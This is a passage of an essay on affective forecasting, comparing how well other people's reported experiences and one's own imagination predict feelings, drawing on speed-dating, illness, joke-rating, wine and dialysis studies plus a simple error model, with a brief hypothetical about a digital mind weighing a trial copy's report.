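Half of the students read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel if the reader assigned them to each one. The other half saw no descriptions and based their predictions on how one student, from a separate group of 25, had felt on being classified as type C. The researchers then told every participant that they were type C. The average error was 63 per cent smaller among students who had relied on another student's reaction than among those who had read the descriptions.

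This experiment partly answers both complaints about the dates. It is more than three times as large, with about 44 forecasters in each group. The event information was also complete, since the students who forecast from it had read the same words that they would later receive as a verdict on themselves.

According to the Crimson, the researchers think that people imagine the features of a situation that are certain to occur and leave out those that are only likely. A student who reads the description of type C imagines the insult, but she probably doesn't imagine deciding a minute later that the reader had been careless, or remembering that she wrote the story in a hurry. The earlier experiments on immune neglect found that people make such excuses quickly and don't foresee making them. The surrogate had already made her excuses when she gave her rating, so the rating reflected their effect.

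Part of the 63 per cent may come from how the students with the descriptions were questioned. They had to predict their feelings about all three types, and comparing C with A as they answered may have made C seem worse than it would have alone. If so, asking them about only one type would have improved their forecasts without any surrogate.

The researchers also described the experiment to 63 other students and asked which kind of information would be more useful. The students chose the descriptions by a wide margin. Their answers are weaker evidence than those of the women who had been on dates, because students who had only heard about the experiment may have imagined the descriptions to be more helpful than they were.

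All 88 students received the same verdict, which made it easy for a surrogate's rating to be accurate. The rating only had to be near the typical reaction to one piece of bad news, and the students probably did react to it in much the same way. The surrogates were strangers to the forecasters, but they were also undergraduates, and the researchers call them neighbours in the forecaster's social network.

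Both events were over in minutes. National Geographic rightly calls dates and feedback from peers "by no means unusual" situations, but people seldom agonise over them. Forecasting errors matter more in choices such as a job or a marriage, which last for years and which people experience very differently. Researchers can't assign people to marriages at random, so nobody has run the same comparison for such choices.

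### A prize followed by a dull task

An earlier study, by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in 2006, shows most clearly why a rating can contain something that a description misses. They recorded how people felt after receiving a prize and then doing a tedious task, and told a new group to expect the same prize and task. Half of the new group learned what the prize was, and the other half learned only how one member of the earlier group had felt. Those who knew the prize predicted their own feelings badly, while those who had only the report predicted them well.

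Walsh and Ayton (2009) suggest in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* that when people knew what the prize was, they imagined receiving it but failed to anticipate how the task would affect their mood. The surrogate had been through the task, so her rating reflected its effect even if nobody mentioned it.

The study didn't compare imagination and surrogation fairly, though. The researchers gave one group only the pleasant half of the event to think about, and the unpleasant half came last and presumably dominated the final rating. Real descriptions often leave out the unpleasant part too, so the result has some practical use, but it doesn't show how people would have done with a fair description of the task.

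The study also seems never to have been published as a separate paper. Walsh and Ayton cite it through *Stumbling on Happiness*, and the list of Gilbert's forecasting articles in Harvard University's *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)* includes none with Norwick as an author. It therefore deserves less weight than the 2009 experiments, which were peer-reviewed.

### Whether hearing the report changes the feeling

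A rating might predict a feeling well only because hearing it helped produce the feeling, as with the cartoons described earlier. In the speed-dating experiment, every woman had read the surrogate's rating before she met the man, including those who had forecast from the profile.

The worry remains even though both groups heard the same thing. Suppose a woman would have rated her date 60 if she had heard nothing, and the surrogate's rating was 80. If hearing the 80 moves her enjoyment a quarter of the way towards it, she rates the date 65.

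| | Forecast | Error if the report had no influence (feeling = 60) | Error if the report had some influence (feeling = 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast copied from the surrogate | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Forecast imagined from the profile | 50 | 10 | 15 |

Imagination is much more accurate than the surrogate's rating if the rating doesn't influence the women's feelings about their dates. With that influence, the two forecasts are equally accurate, and a slightly stronger influence would make the surrogate's rating more accurate. Showing everyone the rating was a sensible way to make the dates comparable in what the women knew, but it also let the rating influence the feelings of women who hadn't used it in their forecasts.

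Nobody knows how strong the pull was. Research on a related suspicion, that people adjust their later ratings to agree with forecasts they have just made, is somewhat reassuring. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, a replication of an experiment on spending money on others, cites evidence against it. In one of the cited studies, people predicted their feelings immediately before a five-minute conversation and reported them immediately after, and the two answers differed greatly. That situation is close to a speed date. If people depart so readily from their own forecasts, they may not stick to a stranger's report either.

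But a person's own forecast and somebody else's verdict are different influences. A woman who hears that another woman had a wonderful time may go in smiling, the man may respond to that, and the date may really be better. Her higher rating would then be honest. This effect matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to learn whether people's reactions are alike, but not to a forecaster who only wants to know how she will feel, provided that she will hear the same report before her own date.

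Researchers could separate the two possibilities by giving some participants an invented rating, as Wilson and colleagues did with the cartoons, or by withholding the rating from some until after the event. The 2009 experiment on dates included neither condition.

### When people have a description as well as a report

In both 2009 experiments the researchers forced people to rely on a surrogate by telling them nothing else. Gilbert acknowledged this to the Crimson and wondered what might persuade people to use other people's experiences in ordinary life. Walsh and Ayton, psychologists at City University in London, point out that in ordinary life people rarely get a surrogate's report without also getting a description of the event. A film review names the stars, and hotel reviews come with pictures. A doctor who told a patient how happy people with her condition are could hardly withhold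 the diagnosis.

In the first of five studies, Walsh and Ayton asked 639 people, nearly all students at British universities, to imagine that a doctor had just told them they were ill. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis, which would connect them to a machine for about four hours on three days a week, or an hour a day at home, until they got a transplant or died. A second group was not told the name of the condition and read only that ten people who had lived with it for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. A third group read both. In each version, a nurse interrupts before the doctor can say more. The respondents then predicted how happy they would be after a year with the condition.

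Walsh and Ayton excluded 48 people who had kidney disease or were close to someone who did, leaving 591 respondents. Those who read only the description predicted a happiness of 3.83, those who read only the report predicted 5.69, and those who read both predicted 4.36. The report raised forecasts, but much less when people also had a description to imagine from.

None of these people went on to develop kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton could not compare the forecasts with later feelings. They scored a forecast as accurate if it was close to the surrogates' 6.5, the average they had found among ten kidney patients in an earlier study. They did this because researchers can't easily track people until they develop a rare illness, and because a scale shift could distort the later ratings. They also relied on the 2009 experiments and the Norwick study as evidence that surrogates' reports predict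 well.

So their results can't count as further evidence for that claim. If researchers tell some people a number and then measure how close everybody's answer is to that number, the people who heard it have a large advantage. The study does measure how far people are willing to follow a report, and they followed it only part of the way.

Respondents' current happiness averaged 6.8, so someone who ignored the illness and predicted no change would have come within about 0.3 of the benchmark on average, closer than any of the three groups. Predicting an ordinary day would also have done well for the exam grades in the previous section.

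In their second study, with 254 people, Walsh and Ayton replaced the real rating of 6.5 with an invented 2.5. Respondents who saw only this rating predicted 3.20, and those who also had the description predicted 3.36. Both were lower than the 3.83 that people in the first study had predicted from the description alone. People's predictions moved toward the false report, as they had toward the true one. A surrogate's rating can therefore make a forecast worse if the surrogate is atypical or the report is wrong.

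The remaining studies dealt with an illness that Walsh and Ayton had made up, piciloma, so that respondents could have no prior ideas about it. They varied the number that the imaginary patients reported, how many patients there were, and the length of the scale. A simple way to summarise the results is to treat each forecast as a mixture,

$$\text{forecast} = w \times \text{report} + (1-w)\times \text{own guess},$$

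where $w$ is the weight that people give to the report. If $w$ is 1 they copy it, and if $w$ is 0 they ignore it. The weight is the change in the average forecast divided by the change in the report. For instance, when the report rose from 3 to 7, the forecasts of people without a description rose from 3.95 to 5.85, so the weight was 1.90 divided by 4, or 0.48. Walsh and Ayton don't calculate weights, but their averages give the ones below.

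| What respondents had | Reports | Average forecasts | Weight on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from 10 patients | 3, 5, 7 | 3.95, 4.78, 5.85 | 0.48 |
| Report from 10 patients, and a description | 3, 5, 7 | 4.59, 5.01, 5.42 | 0.21 |
| Report from 1,000 patients | 3, 5, 7 | 4.01, 5.07, 5.97 | 0.49 |
| Report from 1,000 patients, scale from 1 to 21 | 6, 11, 16 | 8.19, 11.10, 13.10 | 0.49 |

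People gave a report a weight of about one half when they had nothing else, and about one fifth when they also had a description, even though the description mentioned little beyond headaches, shivers, a virus and a tablet.

In the invented case, the original would always have more than its trial copy's report to go on, because it chose the edit and has the technical description. Suppose it had imagined that a month after the mood edit it would give a rating of 6 out of 10. If it gave the copy's rating of 8 a weight of one fifth, as these students did with a surrogate's report, its forecast would rise only to 6.4. This is an inference from people, and a digital mind might weigh reports quite differently.

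### Why people discount a report

Walsh and Ayton ruled out several explanations for this pattern. Averaging reports from a thousand patients instead of ten made no difference, so distrust of a small sample doesn't explain it. Nor does prior knowledge that conflicted with the report, because the pattern appeared with piciloma, which nobody knew anything about, as well as with kidney disease. Random error near the end of a scale pushes answers towards the middle, because someone who has heard a 7 on a nine-point scale has more room to answer too low than too high. But the pattern stayed the same on a 21-point scale that left more room at both ends.

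People keep imagining even when they have only a surrogate's report. In the first study, respondents who had only the report knew that they had "a medical condition", and that phrase seems to have been enough to make them picture one. In the piciloma studies, only about a quarter of the people given just the report gave the reported number as their own forecast.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. A student who rates her happiness at 6 today and hears that people with a chronic illness average 7 has a reason to doubt that falling ill would make her happier. The students who heard that a thousand patients averaged 3 and predicted 4 are harder to excuse. Any one of them might be hardier than the typical patient, but they can't all be hardier unless students in general cope better than the patients did. Walsh and Ayton call the discounting inappropriate, which is fair for a group with no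 evidence that it differs from the surrogates. But the illness was invented, so there is no true answer to check the predictions against.

The usual explanation for why people discount others' reports is that they think they are special. If so, they should trust reports more when the patient is someone else. Walsh and Ayton tested this in the second study by asking respondents to make the same forecast for themselves and for someone close to them, such as a partner. With only the report, respondents predicted 3.20 for themselves and 3.17 for the other person, and the forecasts didn't differ significantly with the description either. Walsh and Ayton suggest that people may regard their partners as special too. That is possible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, and a forecast for a random stranger would have been a better comparison.

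*Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) describes three commonsense theories that people use to predict how much they will like something new. The first is that a description of the thing is more useful than knowing how someone else felt about it. The second is that a friend's feelings are a better guide than a stranger's. The third is that a friend's advice about how much you will like the thing is better than knowing how much the friend liked it.

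Eggleston and colleagues found that people hold all three theories and rely on them too much. Sometimes a stranger's reaction produced better predictions than a description, sometimes a stranger was as good a guide as a friend, and sometimes advice was no better than a report. The theories may still be right much of the time and only fail more often than people expect. The project report on Grantome states, without the "sometimes", that reports from friends and strangers were equally useful.

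Eggleston and colleagues' result on friends weakens one defence of the 2009 experiments. National Geographic suggests that the experiments probably understate the value of other people's experience, because in real life we ask friends, who have more in common with us than strangers do. Gilbert and his co-authors similarly wrote that neighbours disagree even less than people in general do about what is pleasant. But if a stranger is often as good a guide as a friend, the extra similarity doesn't help much, at least for the kinds of thing Eggleston's group asked about.

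The finding on advice also matters for the original, whose trial copy both rates its month 8 and recommends the edit. The recommendation is advice, a judgement about what would suit someone else. In people, such a judgement sometimes adds nothing to the report it accompanies. If the same is true of copies, which is again an inference, the original shouldn't count the recommendation as evidence separate from the rating.

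Gilbert told Time that a former spouse might be the only person who could help you predict life with a new partner. He then objected that he was quite different with his present wife, so his first wife "wouldn't be able to predict very well" what his present wife would experience. He went on to say that he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studies, but his objection was better than he allowed. A surrogate's report is less informative when the event depends on who is taking part. Every student in the second 2009 experiment read the same words about type C, whereas a man's marriage depends partly on whom he marries. The same is true, to a smaller degree, of a speed date.

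### Replications

According to the project report on Grantome, the researchers "replicated the results with a Korean sample" and concluded that the tendency to neglect other people's reports isn't confined to Western cultures. *Just Because You Like It Doesn't Mean I Will Too* (Lee, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) is very probably the published version. Lee and colleagues tested whether East Asians, who conform more in public than Westerners do, are also more willing to accept other people's views in private. In two studies, they gave European American and Korean participants descriptions of unusual combinations of food, information about how much one peer had liked them, or both. The paper's subtitle is "cross-cultural similarities in ignoring others' opinions".

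This study extends the 2009 work to another culture and another kind of experience, but it doesn't repeat the original procedure with new participants, as a direct replication would. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either the speed-dating or the peer-evaluation experiment. Wilson and Gilbert co-wrote both this study and the paper by Eggleston and colleagues. Walsh and Ayton worked independently but never compared a forecast with a later feeling. The experimental evidence that one surrogate's report predicts feelings better than imagination therefore still comes mostly from one group of collaborators.

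According to the same project report, people made smaller forecasting errors after completing a self-affirmation questionnaire, which usually asks them to reflect on values that matter to them. Walsh and Ayton also cite a 2005 study by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson in which exercises that drew attention to adaptation improved people's forecasts about illness and disability, while exercises meant to counter focalism did little. The 2009 experiments compared surrogates with unaided imagination, so a surrogate might have a smaller advantage over someone who had first spent ten minutes thinking about how people get used to things.

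A useful replication of the speed-dating experiment would need several times as many women and a few extra groups. Some women would forecast from a rating of a different man, which would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing what speed dates are generally like. Others would watch a short video of the man before forecasting. A third group would not hear the surrogate's rating until they had given their own, so it could not affect how much they enjoyed the date.

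## When a report should beat imagination: a simple model and studies of taste

Few experiments have compared a stranger's report with imagination, so the model below estimates which should be more accurate in a given case. Its two formulas combine how wrong people's own forecasts are, how much people's reactions differ, and how reliably surrogates report. The model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented, so readers can check them or substitute their own.

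### What each method gets wrong

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what she will feel during an event, on a scale of 100 points. Imagination can go wrong in two ways. Forecasts may be too high or too low on average, by a systematic error $b$, and individual forecasts scatter around that average with a random spread $s$. Together they give

$$\text{mean squared error of imagination} = b^2+s^2.$$

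If $b$ is 20 and $s$ is 15, the mean squared error is 400 + 225 = 625. Its square root, 25 points, is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

A surrogate has been through the event, but she is a different person. Suppose that people's reactions to events of this kind all vary around the same average, with variance $v$, and that any two people's reactions correlate at $r$. Each report also contains noise with variance $e$, because people misremember or choose a number carelessly. If the forecaster averages $n$ reports and adopts the result as her forecast, then

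$$\text{mean squared error of reports} = v(1-r)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)+\frac{e}{n}.$$

To see why, we can split each reaction into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. The shared part cancels when we subtract one person's reaction from another's, leaving the personal parts, each with variance $v(1-r)$. The surrogates' personal parts and the noise in their reports average out as the forecaster asks more people, but her own personal part stays in the error.

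Suppose $v$ is 225, so people typically differ from the average by 15 points, and $e$ is 100, so reports are typically off by 10. With one unrelated stranger ($r = 0$), the mean squared error is 450 + 100 = 550 and its root is 23.5 points, slightly better than imagination. Averaging the reports of ten unrelated strangers lowers the root to 16. Adding more strangers can't bring it below 15, because the forecaster's own reaction would still differ from the average.

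When $r$ is 0, a stranger's rating is useful only because it shows roughly how enjoyable such events are on average. A forecaster who already knew that average could predict it, with an error of 15 points. With these numbers, one stranger's report is more accurate than that prediction only if $r$ is above 0.72, while ten reports are more accurate once $r$ is above 0.13.

The next table gives the typical error at different levels of agreement, first when people's reactions typically differ from the average by 15 points and then when they differ by 25. Imagination's error is 25 points throughout.

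| Agreement between people ($r$) | One report, reactions differ by 15 | Ten reports, reactions differ by 15 | One report, reactions differ by 25 | Ten reports, reactions differ by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 16.0 | 36.7 | 26.4 |
| 0.4 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 29.2 | 20.6 |
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 12.1 |

When tastes differ more, one stranger's report becomes a worse guide than imagination unless people agree closely, and even the reports of ten unrelated strangers do slightly worse. This assumes that forecasters know their own tastes, so their errors don't grow when other people's tastes vary more.

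If imagination's systematic error falls from 20 points to 10, its typical error is 18 points, which makes it more accurate than one unrelated stranger's report but less accurate than ten such reports. With no systematic error, its typical error is 15 points, and it is more accurate than the ten reports too. The dispute over the impact bias is about the size of this systematic error, so it matters for surrogation.

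The model can also show what would let one rating halve the error, as it did in Gilbert and colleagues' speed-dating experiment. With the other numbers unchanged, the women's agreement about the men would have had to be roughly $r = 0.86$, which seems very high for a five-minute conversation. Otherwise, imagination could have had a systematic error of about 43 points, or the women's enjoyment could have varied by only about 6 points. These figures are rough because the published error is probably an average distance, not a root mean square. A large systematic error is the most natural of the three explanations, since the women enjoyed their dates more than they had imagined.

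Asking more people helps more than asking one person repeatedly. Ten reports from the same unrelated stranger would remove most of the noise, but the forecast would still reflect her tastes. Its error would be about 21 points, compared with 16 for one report from each of ten strangers.

The forecaster can also average her own forecast with a report. If the errors are independent, a plain average of her forecast and one unrelated stranger's report has an error of 17 points, compared with 25 for her forecast alone and 23.5 for the report alone. Averaging halves the systematic error and partly cancels the random errors. The best weight on the report is 0.53 for one unrelated stranger and 0.71 for ten. Walsh and Ayton's students gave reports a weight of about a half when they had no other information. That would have been sensible for a single stranger's report, but it was too low for the average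 of a thousand patients if the students' own guesses were about as poor as imagination is in the model.

### Predicting a level and choosing between options

A forecaster often wants to know which of two things she will enjoy more, and the method with the smaller error may not be the better one for that. Suppose a woman can go on only one of two dates, and she imagines both as 20 points less enjoyable than they would be. Because the error is the same for both dates, it doesn't affect her choice. Only random variation in her errors around those 20 points could lead her to choose the wrong date.

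If ratings follow a bell curve, a predictor that correlates at $\rho$ with a person's feelings picks the better of two options with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

In the model, the woman's forecasts correlate with her feelings at $\sqrt{225/(225+225)}$, or 0.71, so she picks the better date 75 per cent of the time. An unrelated stranger's ratings don't correlate with her feelings, so following them is no better than tossing a coin. The stranger's report still has a smaller error than her forecast, 23.5 points compared with 25.

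Some of the evidence favours imagination less than this does. People sometimes rank two options in the wrong order, as forecasters did with the dollar-coin cards, and then even an unreliable report can help them choose.

Studies of taste mostly measure choices. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) used ratings from Jester, a website where visitors rated 100 jokes from -10 to 10. The researchers randomly divided 14,000 people who had rated every joke into communities of 250. Their program learned about people's tastes from some of the jokes, then took pairs from another 25 jokes and predicted which one a given person had rated higher. Two people's ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.11 on average.

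Copying a random member of the community gave the right answer for about 54 per cent of the pairs. The formula above predicts 53.5 per cent from a correlation of 0.11.

Averaging the whole community was better. Suppose each adviser's ratings correlate with the forecaster's at $q$, and the advisers' ratings correlate with each other at $c$. Then the average of $n$ advisers correlates with the forecaster's ratings at

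$$\rho=\frac{q}{\sqrt{c+(1-c)/n}}.$$

With 249 advisers and both correlations at 0.11, this gives a correlation of 0.33 and a success rate of about 61 per cent. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2015) found 62 per cent in an earlier version of the study, *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn*. A crowd that shares little taste can therefore give useful advice, but much of what a person likes can't be predicted from it.

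In the same version, a rule that used only the length of a joke was right 57 per cent of the time, more often than copying a random person. Analytis and colleagues say in a footnote that this conflicts with the speed-dating result, where one stranger's experience predicted better than facts about the man. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Analytis and colleagues scored whether a prediction put two jokes in the right order, whereas Gilbert and his co-authors scored how far a woman's forecast was from her later rating. The joke study also didn't test imagination, since nobody had to picture how funny a joke would be.

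The correlation between people's ratings also depends on what they are rating. Suppose the variance of ratings for jokes is 225, of which 25 comes from differences between jokes that everyone notices and 200 from personal taste. The correlation is 25/225, or 0.11. If the same people, with equally varied personal tastes, rate a much wider range of experiences and the shared part rises to 2,500, the correlation becomes 2,500/2,700, or 0.93. Gilbert's guess that two people's rankings of every possible experience would overlap by 99 per cent could therefore be right even if strangers hardly agree about jokes.

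### One similar person or many people

If tastes differ, it seems natural to ask someone with similar tastes, but it is hard to know who that is. Analytis and colleagues illustrate this with an invented film-goer, Sofia, who is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. She and Bob have given identical ratings to the three other films they have both seen. Bob gave *Fantastic Four* 2.5 out of 5 and *Batman* 2, while her five friends together gave *Fantastic Four* an average of 2.6 and *Batman* 3.2. She would therefore watch *Fantastic Four* if she copied Bob and *Batman* if she followed the group. Sofia can't tell whether Bob shares her taste or merely happened to agree with her about three films.

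Across five jokes, two people with unrelated tastes will typically show a correlation about 0.5 away from zero by chance. The real correlations in the joke data varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.13. So someone who has rated five jokes and looks for her closest match among 249 people will mostly find a person who agreed with her by luck. After 75 jokes, the chance error falls to about 0.12, and she can start to recognise people who share her taste.

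The results follow this pattern. With few rated jokes, averaging everyone, or everyone whose taste seemed at all similar, worked best for more than four fifths of people. After about 15 jokes, strategies that gave more weight to similar people did better than averaging everyone. With 75 jokes, those first two strategies were best for only a tenth of people. Copying the most similar person was almost never the best strategy at any stage. In the 2015 version, it reached 59 per cent with the most experience, while averaging the ten most similar people reached 64 per cent.

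The best strategy also varied from person to person. The whole crowd's opinions predicted more than 70 per cent of choices correctly for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for people whose tastes were opposed to the majority's. People with unusual tastes gained most from finding a few others like them, and needed less experience to do so. The crowd's advice is so poor for them that even a rough estimate of who is similar is an improvement.

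These results fit the finding by Eggleston and colleagues that a stranger is sometimes as good a guide as a friend, since even the best match among 249 people was right only five percentage points more often than a random person. A trial copy would presumably be unusual, because the original would know without comparing any ratings that their tastes matched until the edit.

Jokes are trivial, and the 14,000 participants were probably unusually fond of them, since they had rated all 100 and most of Jester's 73,421 users hadn't. The simulation also measured which advice would work if people followed it, but didn't test whether they would.

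### Similarity, diversity and discrimination

*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2017) models the same problem. In that model, the gain from consulting a crowd depends on the person's taste discrimination (roughly, how sharply their liking differs from one item to the next), the crowd's diversity, and how similar the crowd's preferences are to the person's own. The error formula above includes discrimination only through $v$, since someone who likes all music about equally has little variation to predict. It also assumes that any two people's tastes correlate at the same $r$, so it treats similarity and diversity as one number.

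The formula for the average of $n$ advisers shows that the best advisers agree with the forecaster but not much with each other. Suppose ten advisers each correlate with the forecaster at 0.4. If they correlate with each other at 0.2, their average correlates with her at 0.76. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, it correlates with her at only 0.44, because the other nine mostly repeat the first.

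According to *Taste Test*, an IESE Insight article from Müller-Trede's business school, he and his co-authors tested their ideas in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 108 participants listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the second, participants watched clips from short films and forecast how much they would enjoy the complete films, then watched them a week later and rated them. In both experiments, the simple average of other participants' judgements predicted a person's tastes well.

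A small crowd was often enough. IESE Insight gives 10 to 15 opinions as a rough optimum for crowds that combine similar tastes with diversity. The error in the model above levels off at about the same point. When $r$ is 0.4 and reactions differ by 15 points, the error is 19.2 points with one report, 12.6 with ten, 12.3 with fifteen and 11.6 with an unlimited number.

The film experiment bears more directly than the joke study on whether surrogates beat imagination, because people made a forecast and later had the experience. But the crowd's judgements were not necessarily reports from people who had seen the complete films, since Analytis and colleagues describe the experiments as combining a person's own predictions with those of others. Averaging other people's predictions reduces their individual errors but not an error they share. If ten unrelated people each imagine an event with the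 same systematic error of 20 points and a random spread of 15, a forecaster who adopts their average is off by about 26 points, slightly worse than if she relied on her own imagination. Averaging reports from ten people who have been through the event reduces the error to 16. The film crowds' success may therefore depend on people sharing little error about short films after seeing a clip, which can't be assumed for an unfamiliar illness.

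### Critics and amateurs

A critic might be a better surrogate than an ordinary person because critics have more experience, or a worse one because their tastes are unusual. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, using ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux labels by 14 professional critics and 120 amateurs on the wine app Vivino. Critics' ratings correlated with each other at 0.60, amateurs' with each other at 0.27, and critics' with amateurs' at 0.36. On average, then, an amateur's ratings matched a critic's more closely than another amateur's.

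For each amateur, the researchers held back ten wines, used the other ratings to find similar advisers, and predicted which wine in each pair the amateur had preferred. Advice from critics alone was more than three percentage points more accurate than advice from amateurs alone, whatever the number of advisers. Even the single most similar critic beat the average of several similar amateurs by more than one point. Copying one person did badly in the joke study, but here a critic had rated about half of the wines, so an amateur could judge her similarity to that critic much more reliably than her similarity to another amateur, who had rated about one wine in twenty.

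Adding more critics helped only slightly, as the formula for an average predicts, because critics agree so much with each other. The correlation with an amateur's taste rises from 0.36 for one critic to 0.45 for ten. For randomly chosen amateurs, it should rise from 0.27 for one to 0.46 for ten. In the data, amateurs did not catch up with critics, perhaps because fewer than six of the 120 had rated the average wine, so a full panel of ten was seldom available. With five or more advisers, a mixture of critics and amateurs did best, by a small margin.

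Some of the agreement between critics and amateurs may come from influence. The critics did not taste blind, and amateurs may have read a critic's score before opening the bottle, which would make critics look like better predictors of amateurs' taste than they are. The surrogates' ratings in the speed-dating experiment raise the same concern.

Critics' advantage may also be particular to wine. Analytis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Amatriain and colleagues, who found that a large database of amateur film ratings gave slightly better recommendations than a selection of film critics. Films are cheap to watch, so amateurs can see almost as many as critics, whereas good Bordeaux is expensive.

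### Whom people ask

People seem to share the intuition that similar advisers are best. In four studies in *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011), participants chose music using recommendations. They strongly preferred advisers whose choices resembled their own, and demographic similarity also influenced them. People with highly discriminating tastes preferred a similar adviser to the majority's opinion, and this preference was weaker among less discriminating people. Drawing on the later work, IESE Insight similarly advises that almost any outside opinion helps with something unfamiliar, but that people who know a subject well should look for others who share their tastes.

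Meng, Chen and Bartels (2015), in *Reasoning About Diverse Evidence in Preference Predictions*, showed 201 people a panel of 12 film reviewers, ranked by how closely their tastes matched the participant's, and let each participant choose three. When predicting their own enjoyment of an unknown film, 51 per cent chose the three most similar reviewers, compared with 27 per cent when predicting the average person's enjoyment. The distinction is sensible because a varied panel represents the public better. The researchers supplied the similarity ranking, so participants didn't face Sofia's problem of estimating it from a few shared ratings.

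In a second experiment, 398 people received two favourable reviews, the first from the most similar reviewer and the second from either another similar reviewer or the least similar one. People were more likely to move away from the dissimilar reviewer's opinion when predicting their own enjoyment than when predicting something more verifiable, such as box-office success. Praise from someone with different tastes could therefore count against a film. This makes sense only if the reviewer's tastes are opposed to one's own. In the joke data it would usually be a mistake, because most people's tastes correlated positively with other people's, even if weakly.

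If all the surrogates differ from the forecaster in the same way, neither finding a similar adviser nor averaging a large crowd can correct for it. Amateurs choose which wines to buy and presumably choose those they expect to like, so their ratings may be higher than those of people who were served the wine without choosing it. If every surrogate's rating is 15 points too high for the forecaster, the error from ten unrelated reports rises from 16 points to 22, and with a thousand reports it would still be 21. The model assumes that forecasters and surrogates have the same average reaction. This is reasonable for two students on speed dates, but less so for a healthy person and someone who has been ill for years.

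## Reports from people whose body or mood has changed

A healthy person facing an operation can ask people who have lived with its results for years. These surrogates know the condition well, but it may also have changed them. Years of illness can change what people enjoy, what they compare their days with, and what they mean by a 7 out of 10, while a five-minute date doesn't change these things for the woman who rates it.

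Patients usually rate life with their condition higher than healthy people expect. Sackett and Torrance found in 1978 that patients on dialysis, which cleans the blood when the kidneys fail, rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Someone with a bowel disease may refuse a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, because they overestimate how miserable it would make them. Health services also use ratings like these to decide what to pay for. The psychologist Kahneman (2008) noted in a lecture that Britain, like most countries, consults the public about the value of health states. He argued that the answers measure fear, since the people who compare blindness with perfect health are not blind.

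### Asking patients how they feel at that moment

The patients could be the ones who are wrong, since they might exaggerate their happiness to spare the people who care for them, or remember their good days better than their bad ones. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* by pairing 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. The patients spent about three hours on a machine three times a week, and had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years.

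All 98 carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute period of the day (every two-hour period for the first few pairs), and they rated the mood they had been in just before the beep from -2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). At the end of the week, they estimated how their moods had been. The healthy people also read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how they would feel in that patient's place.

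| Average mood, from -2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Rated at the beeps | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | -0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' mood was 0.13 lower than the healthy people's, which could be chance. The data allow a true difference of up to about 0.3. Healthy people had expected their mood to fall by 1.2 if they were patients, from 0.83 to -0.38, so they greatly overestimated the drop even if the true difference is 0.3. They also got the valence wrong, which is rare in affective forecasting. They expected to feel bad on average, but the patients felt good.

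The patients' recollections matched what they had reported during the week, so they weren't exaggerating. The healthy people remembered their own week as 0.23 worse than it had been. This tendency to underrate their own mood may have slightly lowered their estimates for dialysis, but it is small compared with an error of 1.08.

Patients were much less accurate about how much the illness had lowered their mood. They thought that if they had never had kidney disease, their mood would have averaged 1.16, well above what the healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients imagine the joy of recovering, which would fade, and mistake it for the ordinary mood of a healthy person. So patients' reports of how they felt were a good guide for someone facing dialysis, but their estimates of how much happier they would be without it were not. Eggleston and colleagues drew a similar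 distinction between a friend's reaction and a friend's advice.

The study had no ratings from before the illness. If these patients had been unusually cheerful people, a mood of 0.70 could be a real loss for them, and their guess of 1.16 might be right. Matching on age, sex, race and education doesn't rule this out. Most of the patients the researchers approached also declined to take part. However, 79 per cent of the decliners who received a one-question form filled it in, and their average of 0.74 was no lower than the participants'.

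### Adaptation, scale shift and memory

The beeps removed most of the memory problem but did not prevent scale shifts. A patient whose standards have fallen might tap "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Walsh and Ayton treated the average rating of ten kidney patients as the right answer, which makes sense only if patients and healthy people mean the same thing by the same number.

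The rival explanations of the gap predict different patterns, so researchers can test them.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Patients have adapted and feel better than outsiders expect | Patients report good moods at the moment they feel them, and rank their own illness higher in a list of conditions than outsiders do |
| Patients feel as bad as outsiders expect but use higher numbers | Patients rate every condition higher than outsiders do, and put them all in the same order |
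| Patients remember or notice mainly the good parts | Patients' summaries of a week are higher than their ratings during it |
| Healthy people picture the illness and forget the rest of life | Healthy people's forecasts improve when someone reminds them of what would stay the same |

The last explanation is focalism, which seems to matter less for illness than for football, since the exercises Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson used to reduce it had little effect. A lost match takes up little of the week, but healthy people may be right that dialysis would take up much of their time and thoughts. Their mistake may be about how much they would mind once they were used to it.

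Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested for a scale shift in *Are They Really That Happy* (2008). They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life of someone with each of 25 conditions, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The conditions ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included lung disease, diabetes, a bad marriage and a hated boss.

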